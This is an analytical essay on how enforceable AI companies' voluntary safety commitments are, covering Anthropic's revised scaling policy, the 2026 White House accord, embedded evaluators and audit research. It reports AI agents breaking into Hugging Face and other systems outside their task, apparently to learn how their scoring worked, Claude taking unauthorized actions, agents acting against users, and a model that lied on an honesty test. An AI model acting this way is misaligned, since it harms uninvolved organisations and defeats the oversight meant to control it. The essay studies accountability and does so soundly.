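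The AI results are consistent with this, since the highest-scoring companies were mostly those already working on the risks the commitments described. But the comparison probably makes the AI commitments look better than they were. A plant that broke its promise still had to obey the Clean Air Act, and inspectors could visit it. When the AI companies signed in 2023, no American statute required them to test their models before release.

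### The case for the White House commitments

Defenders of the commitments emphasise speed. White House officials met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and 15 companies had signed by 12 September. Congress would have struggled to pass a law in four months. *Adobe, others join White House's voluntary commitments on AI* (Bartz, 2023), a Reuters report on the second signing, quotes the White House as saying it aims to "move fast – very fast".

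Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments are also more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. Wang and colleagues partly agree, saying that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment and can design their safety work around goals other than avoiding legal penalties.

The commitments also gave companies and governments a common list of topics to discuss, such as red-teaming, the security of model weights and the risk of self-replication. The White House consulted 20 other countries, including India, Japan and the UK, and presented the commitments as a complement to the G7 countries' work on AI. Amazon's Shannon Kellogg said the commitments had become a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world. In May 2024, 16 companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul. Anthropic now lists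 its promises under the White House, G7 and Seoul commitments on one web page, with what it has done about each.

Policymakers can also learn from the faults of the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues criticise them for asking almost the same of all 16 companies, including some that largely do not develop models. In 2024, the White House obtained separate commitments to combat AI-generated sexual images made without consent. This time Meta and Microsoft made different promises, which reflected the platforms they run.

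## Company safety frameworks and Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

None of the eight White House commitments required a company to hold back a model that did badly in its tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to hold back such models. They relied on safety frameworks, a kind of document that Anthropic had introduced eight months earlier. In a safety framework, a developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases a model with those abilities.

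### The Seoul commitments

The signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments included Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, each company agreed to publish a framework, to define thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds them. A company could still release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards kept the risk below the threshold. Each company also chose its own thresholds, so it could set them higher than any model was likely to reach.

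The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from Paris, lists new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. But xAI's was a draft made up largely of placeholders. The company published a fuller version in August, six months late, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies.

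In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with safety frameworks in early 2026. On that count, at least four of the 16 original signatories still had none nearly two years after promising one.

There was already reason to doubt such promises by the time of the Seoul summit. Four developers had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to let government testers examine their models before release, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three had yet to give the UK's institute the agreed access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when its reporter asked British officials whether voluntary commitments were enough, they replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

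### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It covered only catastrophes, meaning damage directly caused by a model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Each level had requirements for protecting models from theft and for releasing them.

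Anthropic would test a model each time its "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Some of the tests were tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks counted as a warning. Anthropic meant the warning to come when the model's effective compute was still a sixth of the level at which the real danger began, so that fourfold growth between two tests would not take the model past that level.

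Anthropic promised to stop training if a warning sign appeared and the next level's security measures were not ready. More generally, it committed to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy.

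The policy included one emergency exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but Anthropic would consult governments first. Ordinary competition did not qualify. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it would not be acceptable for its own language models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

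### From a pledge to a recommendation

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | If competitors neglect safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever the required safeguards are not ready | No exception short of an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Whenever a model in training needs ASL-3 security that is not ready | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
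| 3.0 (February 2026) | Only with a significant lead, or if all its leading competitors have contained the risk | Anthropic makes no promise to pause |

Anthropic weakened the promise in stages. Williams and Freund trace the exception for competitors to a footnote in the second version, from October 2024. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. In May 2025, it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to a model's weights. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees were capable of stealing one.

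Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens by calling it "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". The strongest safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

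Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay, both concerning models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It will delay if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk and its own protections are weaker. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is in a close race with competitors that have not contained that risk.

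Anthropic replaced the general pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that the company calls public but not binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports also cover models used only internally if Anthropic judges that they pose significant extra risks. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do.

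The new version also replaced a threshold that one of Anthropic's models was approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below this threshold, but said that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 set a higher threshold and made the written case a recommendation instead of a requirement.

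### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement of the change that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial it supported left the question open. The company doubted that such ambiguous evidence would persuade others to act, especially when the federal government was prioritizing growth and competitiveness.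 It also doubted that any company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund write that their first reaction to the change was "rather negative". They think an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have led governments to act. They do not expect the same response to a report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is unacceptable and releases the model anyway. They also think a company that blames competition should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have made less demanding promises on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

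Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and then used its exception, it would have had a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. They thought it better to admit the constraint openly. That is a good argument for changing the text, but accepting it means accepting that the pledge offered little protection in the situation it was written for.

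Gallagher reports a further argument from Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. Karnofsky says the old policy created pressure inside the company to conclude that a model lacked dangerous abilities, because finding them could force a damaging slowdown. He does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

This pressure would be even greater if affected people could enforce a pause in court, so a legal right to a pause would be of little use without an audit right. Lawmakers would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous if the company could not show that the model was safe. Claimants in court normally have to prove their own case, and they would probably lose if the evidence were as inconclusive as the biological tests.

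The pledge seems to have had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop classifiers, separate programs that block material about chemical and biological weapons. It activated them in May 2025 as a precaution, without being certain that the model required them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. The claims about Anthropic's motives and influence are its own, but the safeguards exist. By its own account, Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements without undue burden, and it withdrew the promise to pause before it reached levels whose requirements might have been impossible for one company to meet.

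### No outsider could object

Anthropic needed its own board's approval to change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in the company's governance. Employees can report suspected breaches, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. The policy has no equivalent procedure for customers or the public. People at risk from a future model had no claim to the pause, so Anthropic did not need their consent to drop it.

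Outsiders also depend on Anthropic to learn of breaches. In October 2024 the company reported four shortfalls under version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the specified tasks without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, so they may have understated what it could do. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and it changed or clarified the rules in response to three of them. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

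Anthropic promises an annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but this review does not assess whether its models are safe. Version 3.0 requires outside experts to review a Risk Report only if the report covers a model above the highest threshold and its public version omits important information. Anthropic selects the reviewers, although since April 2026 the Trust has had the power to approve its choice and request further reviews.

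A new California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law did not make Anthropic's pledge to pause enforceable. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to comply with the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy outside it.

A framework may still help an injured person indirectly. Wildeford points out that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a widespread voluntary safeguard can become part of the legal standard of care. Classifiers against weapons misuse could become part of that standard, since several developers now use them. A promise to pause is much less likely to, now that Anthropic, which introduced it, has withdrawn it.

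### Other promises under pressure

The Midas Project looks for broken promises by comparing companies' published policies with their releases and asking the companies to explain discrepancies. It records changes and violations on a public dashboard. It does not count kept promises, so its cases illustrate how frameworks fail but cannot be used to estimate how often they do.

In Gallagher's clearest case, xAI said in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. Outsiders could see the breach because xAI had published both the limit and the score, but they could only complain.

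In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics argued that its framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. OpenAI released the model under its own interpretation. If the commitment had been legally enforceable, a court could have decided who was right.

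Google had promised new safety evaluations for any update that brought a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released a version of Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model, then said it had carried out additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. This is plausible, but only Google can confirm it, and a disclosure right would have required it to do so.

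Companies also drop older promises when their business changes. After employee protests in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford notes that Google removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, however, developers stopped some of their work without a court order. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training in some environments after its model Claude took unauthorised actions. The company said it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which it runs models (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude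 took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

These decisions are evidence that companies sometimes put safety before speed. They also show that a company can pause without having promised to. Anthropic acted about six months after it dropped its pledge. It had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

Conviction may partly explain the pauses. Shortly before them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for government help to build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Both companies endorsed it within hours. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. But the break-ins are a simpler explanation for the timing. Axios notes that Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as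 it followed its safety rules. A commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher welcomed the pauses on X, but hoped that companies would act "proactively" next time.

Concern for their reputations would also have led the companies to act after the incidents became public. Both brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an outside review, which suggests they wanted the public to believe their account. The prospect of regulation also gave them a reason to show restraint, although the letter indicates that some of their leaders wanted government involvement.

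No court ordered the companies to act, but the risk of liability may still have influenced them, as the prospect of a court ruling influences divorcing couples who negotiate a settlement. The break-ins had victims outside the companies, and a developer that changed nothing after such an incident would find it harder to defend itself against a negligence claim if another followed.

The timing of the pauses doesn't show which of these motives mattered most, because after the break-ins each of them was a reason to pause. Internal emails and board papers might. Outsiders could obtain those documents through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, but only if someone has a claim that reaches that stage.

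## The 2026 White House accord and the dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, after that summer's break-ins by AI agents, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Later that month, both signed an accord at the White House that calls for external audits.

### A one-page accord

Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with President Donald Trump. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

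1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
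4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

This improves on the 2023 White House commitments, which included no check on whether companies kept them. But the accord sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. It doesn't name auditors, define what would make one qualified or independent, or set standards for testing. A company can choose its own auditor and keep the report private. If the auditor finds a serious problem, the accord doesn't specify what the board committee must do.

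People at risk from the models have no role in any of the four layers. They cannot request an audit, object to the choice of auditor or obtain the report. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time".

### When a broken promise is deceptive

The accord could still have legal consequences. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that public commitments might allow the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to punish companies that break them. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. An advertisement promising an independent audit that the company never arranged would probably meet that test.

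Most breaches would be harder to prove. The accord says companies should have "robust internal processes and controls", and the Cato Institute asks who would decide whether a company's controls are robust. A company that hired a friendly auditor for a week could claim to have kept the promise. Companies can also reduce their legal risk by promising less, since the law on deception punishes them only for misleading statements.

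American courts have long held that private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, so a person harmed by a model depends on the FTC to act. Many state consumer protection laws let individuals sue, but usually only over a loss that the deception caused. A pensioner who lost money to a voice-cloning scam and had never heard of the accord would struggle to show that a false statement about auditors caused her loss.

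An FTC case can, however, lead to an audit. After accusing Facebook of misleading users about privacy, the agency ordered the company in 2012 to obtain outside privacy assessments every two years for 20 years. The order was much stronger than a voluntary commitment because violations could bring large fines, but Facebook's users could not enforce it themselves.

The Cato Institute worries instead that the accord sets no limits on what the government may do to a company that falls short, and that officials could impose sanctions with little justification. A statute giving affected parties a claim would reduce this risk if it defined the breach and the remedy, because a court would then decide whether the company had to pay or act.

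### The dispute over editorial control

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to non-public information. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to using such evaluators and said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and his company said they should have "editorial independence".

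Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said this was still the companies' position on 5 October. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether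 it had made major redactions.

These replies are consistent with much of what Reuters reported. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators' reports. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind already in use, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns may be confidential, so a developer could control most of the evidence in a report by withholding consent, even if it cannot edit the conclusions.

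Evaluators had some public support in these talks. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. But the evaluators had no legal right to enter the companies, so they would get no inside access if the talks failed. In that case, a developer would lose some credibility but could approach another evaluator.

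Evaluators' weak position can affect what they write even after a developer lets them in. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that investigated the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's offices, said they stood by their findings, but that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report.

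### The agreements of October and November

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work inside the company. Its six members have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in "narrow, predefined categories". METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

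METR is the only evaluator with these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR's tier, the highest, adds employee-like access.

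Three weeks later, METR published an assessment from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

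METR also reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the post. That right is broader than the categories Anthropic had described in October. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore cannot check whether another interpretation fits the evidence better than METR's.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. The company said these assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms vary considerably between evaluators:

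| Evaluator and developer | Access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can redact, and METR can criticise the redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months with selected models, training data and approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
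| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Under a further restriction, Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule can keep rumours and misunderstandings out of a report, but it can also keep out a real problem that employees know about and nobody has written down. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

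Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

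The critics are right about the access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* itself states that it is not comparable to "employee-like" access. But this doesn't settle whether OpenAI has kept its commitment under the accord, which was only to have an external evaluator assess whether its controls work. Apollo's assessment comes close to this, since it will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working against its developers. But Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He still welcomes them, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to allow them.

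### What an audit needs besides permission

An auditor who is free to publish may still be unable to find what matters. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how three resources affect an audit's success. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could use (access), how many of the model's responses it received (data), and how large the probe was (computing power). At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answers. Higher levels added the scores or probabilities behind each answer, then the model's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations.

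In the first task, Goyal and colleagues estimated the fairness gap of small models they had trained themselves. This gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, and it can range from 0 to 1. Except with the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error of the estimates by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

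An auditor needs a lot of data to measure bias accurately. Suppose hiring software accepts 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, a gap of 15 percentage points. An auditor who submits 50 randomly chosen applications from each group will typically misestimate the gap by about 10 points, and so could easily conclude that there is hardly any bias. With 5,000 from each group, the typical error falls to about 1 point. The auditor needs only the software's decisions, because the gap is the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates.

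The second task was to detect a developer that cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured how well the probes separated manipulated responses from honest ones, with 0.5 meaning guesswork and 1 meaning perfect separation. Probes given only the final predictions scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. On average, access to the score behind each prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. It is harder for a developer to fake all the calculations that would have led to an answer than to replace the answer itself.

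In the third task, the probes had to detect whether four large language models were lying. Access again mattered most, but one hidden layer provided nearly all the benefit. With no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000.

These scores were for the type of lie that the probes had been trained on. On other types, the average score for probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where models under pressure gave a different answer than they normally would, the scores for two of the models were close to chance. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the lies in their training data. Auditors with a right to examine a model's internals could therefore still miss a new form of deception.

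The exact figures may not apply to real audits, because the first two tasks used small artificial models and a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The broader finding is more reliable, since it follows from where the relevant information is. To check hiring software for bias, an organisation of job applicants may mainly need the right to submit thousands of test applications and the money to analyse the results. A company could allow this without revealing how its model works. But if the company might be giving auditors false answers, someone needs to examine the model's internals.

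### Protecting secrets and publishing findings

Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could later use that knowledge at a rival. Evidence of how much AI speeds up a company's research can help the public judge the risk, but it can also help competitors catch up.

Some protections restrict the evaluators but not their conclusions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team at Anthropic works under binding agreements and cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Reuters reports that negotiators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the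 risk of leaks but could make it harder for evaluators to compare developers.

Another measure under discussion is having the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work. This could stop someone from copying files, but staff would probably speak less openly about safety problems in front of a colleague. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

In January, before the accord, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a more complete system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits. Under their proposal, only a few auditors would see the most sensitive information, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements. AI tools could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The public would receive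 a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full version.

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce already does part of this. The unredacted findings go to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can act on evidence the public never sees, but it is part of the organisation whose models Transluce is assessing.

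Brundage and colleagues also want audit reports to state how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels. They recommend level 1, which reflects the best current practice, as a baseline for the most capable AI systems. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more non-public information, examine the company more broadly, and rely less on what it tells them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues add that findings should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, since a model can change within days of an audit.

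Confidentiality also requires someone to settle disagreements about what to redact. Under the Transluce agreement, disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the same board committee. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, although a bank cannot choose its examiners or redact their reports to the regulator.

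The way American courts handle trade secrets would suit affected parties better. In a lawsuit, a judge can issue a protective order that lets the claimant's lawyers and experts examine confidential documents but forbids them from using the information outside the case. If the sides disagree about what must stay secret, the judge decides. A person with a claim against a developer could therefore have her own expert examine evidence that an embedded evaluator may see but not publish.

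## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and what the victims could demand

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into other organisations' computer systems. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The victims included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neither was involved in OpenAI's work, and only OpenAI had the full records of what the agents had done and why.

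### What Hugging Face knew, and when

On 8 July, OpenAI began testing its models' hacking abilities with tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face by the afternoon of 11 July.

Hugging Face could see the attack in its own systems. In its forensic analysis, it counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But the company didn't know who was responsible. It contacted the FBI and disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. Open Forum's *Running amok* reports that Hugging Face first suspected a deliberate attack by a frontier AI developer, presumably a Chinese one.

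OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report on the incident. It told the public later that month. In a further update, it said the agents had also got into accounts on four other online services, but that it had found no evidence of wider effects there.

Early reports said the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the automated scoring worked. Knowing the agents' aim would help a victim decide which of its files to check, but Hugging Face could not have determined it from its own records.

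No American law clearly required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face anything. State data breach laws generally require the hacked organisation to notify people whose personal data the hackers obtained. If the agents had taken such data from Hugging Face, these laws would have required Hugging Face to notify its users, but would not have required OpenAI to notify Hugging Face.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. According to Goyal and colleagues, the break-in did not trigger this duty because the definition is narrow, covering death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The break-in injured nobody, and the agents were taking part in an evaluation. The evaluation setting made no difference to Hugging Face, because the agents had entered its real systems. Even if the law had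 applied, it would have required OpenAI to report to state officials, not to the victim.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited them back after their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled their data, and again after their second report described the data as incomplete.

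The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Over a thousand of the transcripts were unredacted. This was too much for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

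OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions in advance. The investigators could not query the attack's main model, which OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others.

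The seven questions were about the agents, including what they did and in what order, how they worked together, and why they joined an attack that they recognised as outside their task. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident or its planned fixes. The news site MeriTalk points out that it therefore did not establish when OpenAI learned of the agents' unauthorised behaviour. That timing would be central to a lawsuit by Hugging Face, which would have to show what OpenAI's staff knew and whether they could have stopped the agents sooner, though it may matter little to a researcher studying why AI agents misbehave.

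Wijk and colleagues said the exercise set an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations of such incidents. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI had also given them access while its own investigation was still under way, and the findings they published were unflattering to the company.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, objected that the investigators could not query the model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted many important details about it. On this view, investigators are not independent if they need the company's agreement on what to ask, examine and quote. The investigators' statement about redactions does not fully answer this objection, because it covers only information that mattered to their conclusions, and the agreed questions had already limited what those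 conclusions could be about. The investigators may well have been honest, but an investigation that OpenAI could not control would probably have covered OpenAI as well.

METR had itself proposed something more thorough shortly after OpenAI's disclosure. It wanted AI companies to keep a systematic log of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR had documented 44 incidents in May in which agents at several companies had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so it did not regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off. The investigation at OpenAI met only part of its proposal:

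| What METR proposed | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Investigators can run every model involved | They could not query the main model |
| They receive complete transcripts or can reconstruct the incident | They received about 1,300 transcripts, with a small part of the activity missing |
| They can interview staff | OpenAI staff answered their questions |
| They can search training data for the origins of the behaviour | Earlier incidents during training were out of scope |
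| They assess whether the planned fixes address the causes | The planned fixes were out of scope |
| A full investigation may take weeks or months | They spent six days on site |

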